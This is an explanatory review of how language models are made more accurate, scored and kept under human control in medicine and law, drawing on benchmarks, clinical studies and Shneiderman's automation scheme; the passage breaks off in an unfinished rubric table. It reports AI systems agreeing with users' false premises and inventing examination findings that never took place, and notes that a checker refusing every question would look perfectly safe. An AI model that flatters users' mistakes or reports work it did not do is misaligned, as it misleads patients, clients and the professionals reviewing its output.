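# Model accuracy, domain-specific metrics and human control for language models in law and medicine

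## The three proposals and the terms they use

Large language models are computer programs that learn to generate, translate and summarise language from very large amounts of text. Doctors and lawyers use them, and so do patients and people with legal problems who have no professional to ask. The models sometimes produce false statements that are as confidently worded as true ones. Researchers have proposed three remedies for law and medicine: make the models more accurate, test them with metrics based on what counts as a good or dangerous answer in each profession, and design the surrounding systems so that a person can direct and correct the output. People disagree about which should take priority and whether progress on one helps or harms the others.

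A medical example comes from Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of its search results. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, The Guardian reported in *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026). Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said following it could be really dangerous, according to Search Engine Journal. The advice resembles ordinary guidance on healthy eating, so a patient has little reason to doubt it. Google disputed the reporting, saying that many of the examples were based on incomplete screenshots and that the vast majority of its summaries are factual and helpful.

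The legal example is *Mr Branden Deysel v Electra Lift Co* (2025), a decision of the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. Deysel resigned in October 2022 and later used ChatGPT to prepare a claim against his former employer. Its output stated that the company had breached various employment laws and suggested several legal actions. The deputy president who heard the case saw "no basis for this advice" and called the proceedings hopeless. Deysel had also filed 919 days late, when the limit was 21 days, and Byrnes cautions in *Use of AI criticised by FWC*, a commentary for the law firm Swaab, that the use of ChatGPT did not decide the matter. It did help to bring a claim that should never have reached the tribunal, at the expense of the tribunal and the employer.

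Such harm often falls on someone other than the person who asked. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) describes a suit that the insurer Nippon Life filed against OpenAI in March 2026, alleging that ChatGPT induced a woman to bring a frivolous case that did the company significant financial harm. Harm can also be delayed. *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* (Live Science) reports on a 60-year-old who began taking sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and went to an emergency department three months later with paranoia and other psychiatric symptoms.

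Clients and patients are badly placed to notice such errors because they lack the expertise they are seeking. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, says that non-experts struggle to identify plausible, well-written falsehoods without an outside way to check them. It also describes automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny, which grows under time pressure or when the user knows little about the subject. Warnings are a weak defence. ChatGPT's output had recommended that Deysel consult a lawyer or a union representative, but he did not. Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, argues that Google gives too little prominence to the warning that its medical summaries may be wrong.

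### The basic terms

These errors are usually called hallucinations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information that an AI system generates and presents as factual. Law and medicine need a slightly wider definition because professionals in these fields rely on sources. Here, a hallucination is fluent output that is false or that its cited source does not support. A sentence that states the law correctly but cites a case about something else therefore counts as a hallucination. Current models still hallucinate, as Inside Privacy notes in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

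Developers have two common ways to give a model specialist knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on additional examples, such as patients' questions paired with doctors' replies. This changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that later answers are closer to those examples. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged and uses software to search a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question. The model writes its answer from these passages and can cite them, and the system can also show them to the user. When a statute changes, the operator of a retrieval system can replace the document, whereas a fine-tuned model needs more training.

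A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, or metric, that researchers use to compare models. The metric matters as much as the tasks. A multiple-choice question has an answer key, but a paragraph of medical advice can be wrong in many ways, so someone has to decide which errors the metric counts.

Human control means a person's power and practical means to direct, check, change or refuse what a model produces. Human review is one form of it, in which a person checks an output before it takes effect. Bengio and colleagues call nearly the same arrangement "human in the loop". A hospital where doctors must read and correct a machine-drafted discharge letter before it goes out has human review. If the hospital also decides which patients' letters the model may draft, or stops using the model after a bad month, it exercises broader control. The practical means are as important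 as the formal power. A doctor who must correct letters but has only a few seconds for each has little control over them. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the more extreme example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader had time to react, which would leave the traders' authority meaningless.

### The study that joined the three proposals

*Walking a Tightrope* (Hung, Ben Rim and colleagues, 2023) sets out the three proposals together. The five researchers worked for the technology company NEC and wrote while the European Union was still drafting its AI Act. They expected the Act to classify medical and legal uses of language models as high-risk. They wanted to know how well models performed on medical and legal tasks, and whether existing metrics measured that performance correctly.

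They chose two small open models, GPT4ALL-J and GPT4ALL-MPT, with 6 and 7 billion parameters, and tested each with and without fine-tuning on about 13,000 examples from the domain. For comparison, they used GPT-3.5-turbo, the much larger model then behind ChatGPT. All three are long obsolete, so their scores are weak evidence of what a model can do today. The fine-tuning was also modest, adjusting only some four million parameters in each model and taking about five hours on one graphics processor. Roughly three-quarters of the legal examples came from a Reddit forum for legal advice, and a similar share of the medical ones came from HealthCareMagic, a collection of patients' questions with doctors' replies.

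The team used six datasets, three for each domain, and scored the results with two automatic metrics for factuality. QAFactEval compares the content of a generated text with a reference answer. UniEval scores a text for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The table gives the QAFactEval scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each arrow points from the score before tuning to the score after.

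| Dataset and task | GPT4ALL-J | GPT4ALL-MPT | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BillSum: summarise US bills | 0.369 → 0.487 | 0.539 → 0.581 | 0.547 |
| CaseHOLD: pick the correct holding of a cited case | 0.736 → 0.750 | 0.570 → 0.595 | 0.637 |
| LawStackExchange: answer legal questions | 0.472 → 0.403 | 0.492 → 0.542 | 0.465 |
| RCTSum: summarise clinical trials | 0.826 → 0.824 | 0.803 → 0.936 | 0.756 |
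| PubMedQA: answer yes, no or maybe from a research abstract, with a reason | 0.512 → 0.656 | 0.845 → 0.679 | 0.625 |
| iCliniq: answer patients' questions | 0.424 → 0.462 | 0.568 → 0.599 | 0.546 |

Tuning raised nine of the twelve scores and lowered three, including a large drop for GPT4ALL-MPT on PubMedQA. Five of the six datasets also supplied training examples, so part of the gain may come from practice with the task format. The ranking also changed with the metric. On QAFactEval, at least one tuned small model beat GPT-3.5-turbo on every dataset, while on UniEval, GPT-3.5-turbo came first on all three legal datasets.

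A metric can give a high score to a reply that doesn't answer the question. The instruction for PubMedQA was to answer "with (yes, no, maybe)" and give a reason. A typical question is whether oxybutynin, a bladder drug, causes irregular heartbeat in children. GPT4ALL-J responded to one prompt by copying out the options, "(Yes, No, Maybe)", and nothing else. QAFactEval gave this reply 0.5, because the list contains the correct answer along with the wrong ones, and UniEval gave it 0.946.

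Hung and colleagues took the factuality scores as evidence that the models were not ready for high-risk use, since only some combinations of model and dataset scored above 0.9. Their own example weakens that inference. If a non-answer can score 0.946 on a metric, a low score on it is not strong evidence of a bad model. Their finding about the metrics is better supported, and it does not depend on which models were current in 2023.

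The safety scores support the same conclusion. Detoxify detects toxic language, and SafetyKit checks for problems such as agreeing with offensive statements or giving a false impression of what the model can do. Every model scored above 0.94 on both metrics for every dataset. The researchers also read ten answers from each domain and judged 8 of the medical answers and 3 of the legal ones problematic. The medical answers came from the untuned GPT4ALL-MPT, which had scored 0.973 on both safety metrics for that dataset. One of them referred to pictures the patient had supplied, although the model could not process images. Another recommended cleaning a dog bite, where the reference answer called for an injection. In a legal answer, the model wrote that a website might not need users' explicit consent for cookies but did not explain when that would be true. None of these answers is rude or hateful,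 so a toxic language detector would not flag them.

Ten answers is a very small sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 8 in 10 runs from about 44 to 97 per cent, and around 3 in 10 from about 7 to 65 per cent. The comparison also does not show that the models were safer in law than in medicine, because the legal answers came from the tuned version of the model and the medical ones from the untuned version. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet consulted medical or legal experts, so no professional confirmed which answers were harmful. The hand check still shows that a model can get a near-perfect safety score while giving answers that no doctor should give.

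Hung and colleagues drew three conclusions from these results. First, models need to improve, through training methods that produce more factual text and through retrieval, which makes it possible to compare the generated answer with its source. Second, metrics need to improve. Test sets should resemble real use, and domain experts should help build them, because lay people may not know enough to mark the answers correctly. The experts should also help decide which safety checks each field requires, and whoever publishes an automatic metric should document how it works, what its scores imply and what it is suited to measure. Third, systems should let the human user manage the model and have the final say. The researchers assume that the work on models and metrics will never be finished, and nobody can come close to guaranteeing the quality of every output.

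### High automation with high human control

The last proposal uses a scheme from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. Engineers had long placed automation and human control at opposite ends of one line. A widely cited list from 1978 has ten levels: at level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Each step up the list reduces the person's control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, replaced the line with two axes, one for the degree of automation and one for the degree of human control, so a design can score high on both.

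Shneiderman's medical example is a device that gives pain relief after surgery. A simple morphine drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A more automated device could set the dose from body sensors, but sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels. A third design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for more, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. Shneiderman favours a fourth design, which keeps the trigger and adds sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose. It also explains to the patient why there are limits and lets a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of devices at once.

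Shneiderman aims for high automation and high human control where a task is complex, poorly understood and different each time, as much legal and medical work is. He does not want both in every case, since an airbag has to act before anyone can intervene and a pianist wants no automation at all. He also observes that people in medical care and legal advice may have time to reflect on a recommendation or consult a colleague, which the driver of a car does not. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a recent restatement of the scheme, treats over-automation and over-control as separate risks. The pain device has a lockout because a patient with complete control could take a fatal dose.

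Hung and colleagues turned the scheme into two steps for language models. The system first shows human-readable evidence for the model's answer, such as source text from a retrieval system. A person then verifies the answer through a dedicated interface and can approve it, edit it or ask the model to revise it. In the dog-bite case, a doctor would see the advice to clean the wound next to a passage from a treatment guideline, notice that the passage also calls for an injection, and correct the answer.

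Shneiderman's everyday examples of high automation with high control include the phone camera. If the camera focuses on a bush, the user can see this on the screen and tap the person standing behind it. Control is easy in this case because the mistake is visible. Mistakes in a legal memo usually aren't, and the evidence is meant to reveal them. Evidence can reveal that a source contradicts a claim, but it is less helpful for finding omissions. If the system had retrieved only a passage on cleaning wounds, its incomplete advice would have looked well supported.

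Hung and colleagues did not test their third conclusion. They built no interface and observed no doctor or lawyer using one, so it rests on argument, while the other two conclusions have at least some data behind them. Shneiderman offers examples and principles, and he lists objective measures of control and autonomy among the topics that still need research.

### Two senses of "trade-off"

A trade-off between the three proposals can mean that they compete for money and expert time. All three need work from the same professionals. A physician who spends an afternoon writing test questions cannot spend it checking a model's answers to patients, and a hospital that pays for a better model has less money for reviewers. More money or more experts would ease this kind of trade-off.

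A larger budget does not settle the other kind of conflict, in which improving one part makes another work worse. Shneiderman mentions that people can lose the skills they will need when the automation fails, and that they find it hard to stay vigilant when they seldom have to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 10 errors in 100 answers and a reviewer catches 6, so 4 reach the client. A better model makes only 5 errors, but the reviewer has grown used to finding nothing and now catches 1, so 4 still reach the client. Metrics can interfere in a similar way. UniEval gives fluent text higher scores, so a developer who picks the model with the highest score may be picking the one whose mistakes are hardest to spot.

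Both effects are plausible, but experiments would have to measure how large they are in law and medicine. Shneiderman's warning about vigilance draws on drivers who trusted Tesla's Autopilot too much, and a driver at speed has far less time to check the system than a lawyer who has an afternoon to read a draft.

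## How model accuracy is raised and which errors remain

Developers have several ways to reduce a model's errors from 10 in 100 answers to 5. They can build a larger model or one that works through a problem before answering, tune a model on professional text, give it documents to answer from, have a second model check its answers, or let it decline questions when its confidence is low. Each method removes some kinds of error and leaves others, and a doctor or lawyer who reviews the output needs to know which remain.

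### Larger models and reasoning models

A larger model has more weights and usually learns from more text, so it can reproduce more facts and patterns. A reasoning model is also trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. For a patient with chest pain, it may list the possible causes, compare each with the test results and discard those that don't fit. It doesn't need medical or legal documents supplied with the question. The gain comes from the training and the extra computing time spent on each answer.

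*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, with the older GPT-4. On 70 difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview listed the exact or a very close diagnosis in 88.6 per cent, against 72.9 per cent for GPT-4 in an earlier test. On five written cases about how to manage a patient, the median score rose from 42 per cent with GPT-4 to 89 per cent with o1-preview. On six older diagnostic cases, the increase from 92 to 97 per cent was not statistically significant. The two models differ in more than their reasoning, so the gains cannot be attributed to reasoning alone.

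A model may have already seen the answers to published cases in training. To check this, the researchers compared o1-preview's scores on cases from before and after the end of its training data. It scored 79.8 per cent on the earlier cases and 73.5 per cent on the later ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Upgrading a model can also introduce errors. Of the 70 cases, o1-preview did better than GPT-4 on 17, the same on 48 and worse on 5. Switching to the better model would help a hospital on far more cases than it would hurt, but staff who know the old model's mistakes will not expect the new ones. Reasoning also cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. If a court overruled a precedent after the training data ended, a model that reasons longer from that precedent will still give a wrong answer, though it will argue for it better.

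### Fine-tuning on professional text

In Hung and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning improved most factuality scores but lowered a few, so even modest tuning could do harm.

MedGuard, an older benchmark from *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), gave a more discouraging result. It has 1,000 multiple-choice questions on ten aspects of safety, including privacy, bias, spelling mistakes in the question and pressure to agree with the user. GPT-4 had the highest average score of the eleven models tested, at 0.71, and the general open model Llama-3-70B scored 0.67. The two models tuned for medicine, Meditron-70B and PMC-LLaMA-13B, had the lowest averages, at 0.29 and 0.22, and both scored zero on confidentiality. One confidentiality question is why a particular patient in a hospital database had a long stay, and the possible answers are four diagnoses and "I don't know".

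Yang and colleagues thought the tuning was the likely cause. Their comparison cannot establish this, because the two medical models were built on older base models than Llama-3. PMC-LLaMA also got none of the 100 hallucination questions right, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it had trouble with the answer format as well as the medicine.

Newer tests support the same conclusion, with similar limits. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, found that recent general models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 typically started with high resistance to hallucination, while older models, including those built for medicine, often started with low resistance. Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Med-HEAL*, tested BioMistral-7B, a small model tuned on medical research papers, with 962 questions about real hospital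 discharge summaries. It answered 74.1 per cent correctly when the question came with one summary, 62.3 per cent with two and 38.9 per cent with three. Questions that span three summaries may be harder in themselves, but training on research papers does little to prepare a model to find the right line in a long patient record.

Liao and colleagues add that developers have to repeat the tuning as guidelines and drug approvals change, and that repeated tuning can erase abilities the model had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. All this evidence is about small or old tuned models. It shows that a model labelled as medical is not necessarily safe, but it does not show that tuning a strong current model would make it less safe.

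### Retrieval

Retrieval begins before anyone asks a question. Software splits the collection of documents into passages, and a program called an encoder converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the encoder converts it too, and the software ranks the passages by a measure such as cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

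Here q is the vector of the question and d is the vector of a passage. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The software adds the highest-ranked passages to the question before the model answers.

Retrieval can fail at each step. The collection may not contain the right document, or the ranking may put the wrong passage first, since similarity measures whether two texts concern the same subject and not whether the passage is good authority. A decision that a higher court has overruled may resemble a lawyer's question as closely as the decision that replaced it.

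A model can also receive the right passage and fail to apply it. In *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.3, with web browsing switched on, a multiple-choice question about treating chronic osteoarthritis. One option was rofecoxib, a painkiller withdrawn worldwide in 2004 because of its risks to the heart and blood vessels. The model acknowledged the withdrawal, which appeared in its search results, and recommended the drug anyway. In a similar test, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose bromfenac, another withdrawn painkiller. These are single examples, so they give no error rate, and a multiple-choice question pushes a model to choose one of the options. Kim and colleagues make the more general point that retrieval can help less when a model struggles to reconcile the retrieved text with what it learned in training.

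### A second model that checks the first

The checker can be a different model, or the same model with new instructions. Liao and colleagues used the same model. It answers a question about a patient's record, then reviews its answer and names the most serious error it can find. If it finds one, the software retrieves a similar mistake and its correction from a stored collection, and the model rewrites its answer. Finally, the model compares the two versions and keeps the original if the rewrite is worse. This method raised accuracy significantly in three of five small open models. Showing the models examples of past mistakes without the self-review helped little.

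A checker with the same weights as the model it checks lacks the same information, such as a drug's withdrawal after the training data end. Osama and colleagues therefore use one model to propose a treatment, extract the name of the drug, and then audit the proposal by searching the web for bans and safety alerts. If the search finds one, the model tries again, up to three times, and recommends nothing if no safe option turns up. On 103 questions whose expected answer was a withdrawn, banned or restricted drug, this cut unsafe recommendations by about 53 per cent across five open models.

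That leaves almost half of the unsafe recommendations in place, on questions that the researchers had designed for the auditor to catch. The count may also overstate the errors, because some of the drugs carried only a "black box" warning, the strongest warning on a US drug label, and doctors may still prescribe them. A larger problem is that the test cannot show how often the auditor would block a drug that a patient needs, so a system that refused every question would have had a perfect safety record.

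A supervising model can also work during a conversation. AI co-clinician, a research system from Google DeepMind, has a "Talker" that speaks with the patient by video and a "Planner" that tracks symptoms, possible diagnoses and questions not yet asked. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, found that the version with the Planner scored higher than the Talker alone in every area of the consultation, with some of the largest gains in history-taking and detecting warning signs. The check made replies slower. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, reported that patients waited an average of 21.4 seconds for each reply under this design, and cut the wait to 2.6 seconds by running the models in parallel.

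### Abstention

Abstention changes which answers reach the user without changing the model's knowledge. The system needs a confidence score for each answer, which it can get, for example, by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often the answer stays the same. The developer then sets a threshold, and the system declines to answer when the score falls below it.

Suppose a model answers 860 of 1,000 questions correctly. The figures below are invented and assume that the model's confidence is a fairly good guide to whether its answer is correct.

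| Questions the system answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on answered questions | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 860 | 140 | 86.0% | 0 |
| The 900 most confident | 818 | 82 | 90.9% | 42 |
| The 700 most confident | 668 | 32 | 95.4% | 192 |
| The 400 most confident | 392 | 8 | 98.0% | 468 |

Leaving 600 questions unanswered raises the model's accuracy from 86 to 98 per cent, although the model has learned nothing. It would have answered 468 of those questions correctly. A hospital can pass them to a doctor if it has enough doctors, but someone who turned to the model because no professional was available may get no advice at all.

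The gain depends on how well the confidence score predicts correctness. If the two were unrelated, accuracy would stay near 86 per cent at every threshold, and declining questions would only make the system less useful. Even a good score leaves the errors about which the model is most confident, such as the eight in the last row. A reviewer who knows that the system declines doubtful questions has good reason to trust those eight wrong answers.

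### What current medical systems achieve

In the best-known study, Brodeur and colleagues gave the text of records from 76 real emergency department cases at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to the full version of OpenAI's o1 model and to two attending physicians. All three proposed diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians judged the answers blind and could almost never tell which came from the model. According to the Czech broadcaster ČT24, the research team did not tidy the records first. The table shows the share of cases in which the model and each physician gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

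| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the records contained the least information. Its score of 67.1 per cent corresponds to 51 of 76 patients, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 56 to 77 per cent. By admission, its lead over the better physician was two patients. The comparison included only two physicians, and the task was entirely on paper, which favoured the model. The researchers point out that decisions in an emergency department are often about who needs care first and where to send them, and that a correct diagnosis is only part of this. They call the experiment a proof of concept and ask for trials in real care. OpenAI has since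 replaced o1, so newer models may do better.

Google DeepMind tested AI co-clinician as a reference tool for doctors and as a system that talks to patients. The doctors' version retrieves medical evidence and checks its citations. Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026) report in *AI co-clinician* that this version made no critical error in 97 of 98 realistic primary care questions, using an adapted version of the NOHARM test, which counts both wrong and missing information. The Decoder reports in *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* that doctors in blind comparisons preferred AI co-clinician's answer in 63 cases and the answer from GPT-5.4 with search in 30.

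The lead was much smaller on RxQA, a benchmark of 600 pharmacist-checked questions about medicines. On the multiple-choice version, AI co-clinician scored 73.3 per cent and GPT-5.4 with search scored 72.7 per cent, a difference of at most four questions. When the questions were open-ended, as they are in practice, the scores were 95.0 and 90.9 per cent. The Decoder reports that primary care doctors scored 61.3 per cent on the multiple-choice version with reference books and 48.3 per cent without. The comparison with the doctors is only approximate because DeepMind used only the openly available part of the benchmark.

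Talking to patients was harder for AI co-clinician. Shah and colleagues ran 120 simulated video visits, 30 for each of four arms: AI co-clinician, the same system without its Planner, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and a group of three experienced primary care physicians. Junior doctors acted the patients in 20 scenarios and scored each visit straight afterwards. They knew when they were talking to a human doctor, which may have influenced their scores. The physicians did better overall. In comparisons of seven skills in each scenario, they scored higher than AI co-clinician 72 times and lower 19 times, with 49 draws. AI co-clinician equalled the physicians in triage, at 91.7 per cent, but scored 66.7 per cent to their 86.7 per cent on detecting warning signs and 51.5 per cent to their 73.2 per cent on physical examination.

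A few months later, Nagda and colleagues, also at Google, reported the opposite ranking for a newer system called AMIE (Video), built on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 100 acted scenarios, it earned 83 per cent of the points on case-specific checklists, compared with 68 per cent for ten primary care physicians. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 77 per cent for the physicians.

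Part of this reversal may come from differences in the doctors and test conditions. Physicians in the earlier study averaged 85 per cent on their checklists. The later study used different doctors and cases, and the doctors had to keep their cameras off. They often asked questions instead of guiding the patient through an examination, which lost them many points, but Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how often such remote examinations are clinically necessary. The two studies support the view that these systems are improving quickly, but the gap between 83 and 68 per cent does not measure how much better the system is than doctors in general.

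Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, addresses the cost of reaching a diagnosis as well as its accuracy. It is a layer of software that directs an existing language model. In the benchmark for it, the doctor or model must ask questions and order tests step by step, and each test adds to the bill. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) gives these results:

| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
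|---|---|---|
| Physicians, median 12 years' experience | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, more accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In the cheaper setting, the added software barely changed o3's accuracy but cut its costs by about 70 per cent. It raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies. The physicians' 20 per cent accuracy reflects how hard the cases are and is a poor guide to ordinary practice, where most patients have more common conditions. The study has since passed peer review with a second set of cases, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), but it still used simulations instead of real consultations.

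None of these results can replace a test of legal work. A later scan or biopsy can often confirm a diagnosis, but a legal answer depends on the jurisdiction and the date, and may stay in dispute until a court rules.

### The errors that remain

Invented facts may no longer be the most common kind of hallucination, though they are the best known. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the 348 wrong answers that BioMistral-7B gave about discharge summaries, allowing more than one label for each. It marked 98.0 per cent as factual errors and 82.2 per cent as incomplete reasoning, but only 5.2 per cent as containing fabricated sources. Most of the mistakes came from misreading or failing to combine information in the record. The exact shares are uncertain because people did not check all of GPT-4o's labels.

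In video consultations, Shah and colleagues found that AI co-clinician sometimes reported the results of examinations that had never taken place, including sounds a doctor would need a stethoscope to hear. They call this new type of error "contextual completion", in which the system fills in the finding that such a case would normally have. The error is dangerous because the invented finding fits the rest of the case, so a doctor who reads the notes later has no reason to question it.

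Omissions are also hard to notice, because every sentence in the answer can be true. In an example from Liao and colleagues, a model asked for a patient's discharge medicines names metoprolol and lisinopril. It leaves out two others in the record, atorvastatin and the blood thinner warfarin, which requires careful monitoring. In the simulated visits, AI co-clinician did not properly screen a patient with depression for self-harm, and evaluators noted that AMIE (Video) sometimes gave no advice about warning signs.

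Models can also err when a user's question contains a false premise, because a model trained to be helpful may build on it. In a MedGuard test question, a doctor claims from experience that bupropion alone is the most effective way for a patient to stop smoking, and asks whether the model agrees. The eleven models did relatively well on such questions, averaging above 0.60, but still agreed with a mistaken doctor in many cases.

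Legal questions often contain false premises. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), an early study of general models and US case law, Dahl and colleagues found that the models often failed to correct a user's mistaken legal assumptions. The models they tested are now old, but the risk is easy to illustrate. If someone asks for help preparing a claim within 60 days when the limit is 21, a well-organised 60-day plan would be worse than no answer. Better retrieval on how to write the claim would not help unless the system also checked the deadline.

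Finally, the same model can give different answers to the same question. It chooses each word from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature determines how much chance affects the choice. Small changes in wording can also alter an answer, even when chance is minimized. Yang and colleagues set the temperature to zero, changed only the gender or race in a patient's notes, and asked for the risk of death. They counted an answer as correct if it stayed the same, and no model scored above 0.3 for race.

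Doctors are inconsistent too. Brodeur and colleagues compared clinicians' and two models' estimates of how likely a disease was before and after a test, and the clinicians' estimates varied much more than either model's. But inconsistency makes a model's mistakes harder to catch in testing. If a model makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 50 runs of a question, a benchmark that runs the question once has a 98 per cent chance of missing it.

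### Average accuracy and rare severe errors

Higher average accuracy means fewer errors in total, but it does not necessarily mean fewer severe ones. Suppose one model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, 5 of them severe, and its successor makes 50, also with 5 severe. Accuracy has risen from 90 to 95 per cent, but the risk of serious harm is unchanged.

Several results suggest that accuracy and safety do not always improve together. Yang and colleagues found that models improved more in accuracy than in safety. Brodeur and colleagues separately tested "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those that a doctor must consider at once because missing them could be disastrous. o1-preview included a median of 92 per cent of them, which was not significantly better than GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents, although it had clearly outscored all three on the written quality of its reasoning. With only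 18 responses from the model, the study could have missed a real improvement. It therefore leaves open whether reasoning models help with the most dangerous conditions, despite the gains elsewhere.

An average can also hide a near-total failure on one task. In automated tests of single skills, AMIE (Video) scored 59 per cent overall but 3 per cent on nystagmus, an involuntary eye movement that can indicate a neurological problem. A clinic that knew only the overall score might let the system assess patients with dizziness.

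Measuring rare errors also requires large tests. AI co-clinician made one critical error in 98 questions, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 per cent. If a model made no severe errors on 3,000 representative questions, a tester could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Doctors' own rate of severe errors is the proper comparison, and it is just as hard to estimate from a few dozen cases. But a model can repeat its mistakes on a much larger scale. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI figures that Osama and colleagues cite. If each asked one question, a severe error in 1 of every 1,000 answers would affect 40,000 people a day.

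## How medical answers are scored

The simplest tests use medical exam questions, which have one right answer. Patients and doctors mostly ask open questions, so researchers have tried other ways to score the replies. They count the words a reply shares with a reference answer, ask doctors to label each sentence, check the reply against a list of criteria, or weight its errors by the harm they could do.

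### Exam questions and shared words

MedQA, a benchmark from 2021, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The score is the share of correct answers, which a computer can calculate without a doctor's help, so the benchmark is a cheap and objective test of medical knowledge. But doctors do not choose from four listed answers when they see a patient, and the patient may leave out a detail that an exam question would include. MedHELM, which Bedi, Cui and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, evaluates models on a wider range of medical tasks.

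Automatic scores first developed for translation and summarisation compare a model's written answer with an expert's. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, and BERTScore compares vectors that represent the words. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) argues that these scores measure surface similarity and fail to capture medical meaning.

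The simplest ROUGE score can rank a dangerous error above a correct statement. Suppose a doctor's note reads "The patient has no chest pain" and a model writes "The patient has chest pain". Five of the six words in the doctor's sentence also appear in the model's, so the model's sentence scores 5/6, or 0.83. The correct sentence "He denies any pain in the chest" contains only three of the six words and scores 0.50. In 2023, Hung and colleagues found related faults in newer automatic metrics.

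### Errors counted by doctors

Asgari and colleagues had doctors check clinical notes written by a language model. The model wrote a note from each of 25 transcripts of primary care consultations. The researchers repeated this in 18 experiments with different instructions and workflows, which produced 450 notes. Fifty doctors reviewed the notes, with two checking each one and a senior clinician settling disagreements. The doctors marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was "major" if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

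| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors found | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The omission rate is a little over twice the hallucination rate, but the two have different denominators and can't be compared directly. The last row, calculated from the totals, allows a fairer comparison. A hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for over three times as many major errors. A hospital that counted only hallucinations would miss most of the major errors in these notes.

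The counts of errors labelled by doctors also helped the researchers decide which changes to the system to keep. A revised prompt cut major hallucinations from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10 across 25 notes. Another seemingly sensible change, having the model extract facts from the transcript and then write the note from them, increased major hallucinations from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47 compared with the same earlier experiment.

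Asgari and colleagues cite earlier estimates that notes written by people contain at least one error and four omissions on average. The model's notes averaged about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions, which suggests that they were no worse than notes written by people. The comparison is rough because the studies used different notes and definitions. The method is also labor-intensive, since doctors have to read every sentence again whenever the developer changes the model or the prompt.

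### Rubrics written by clinicians

For each question, doctors write a rubric, a list of criteria with positive points for what a good answer should contain and negative points for what it should not. A grader then checks every new answer against the same rubric, so doctors do most of their work only once. The score is the points earned divided by the total of all the positive points.

In this invented example, a rubric is used to score three answers to a parent who asks how to treat a two-year-old with a fever. Answer A suggests paracetamol, lists the warning signs and recommends fluids. Answer B gives the same advice but offers aspirin as an alternative, and aspirin can cause a rare and serious illness called Reye's syndrome in children. Answer C also gives the same advice as A and adds that the dose of paracetamol depends on the child's weight, but the dose it gives is ten times too high.

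| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
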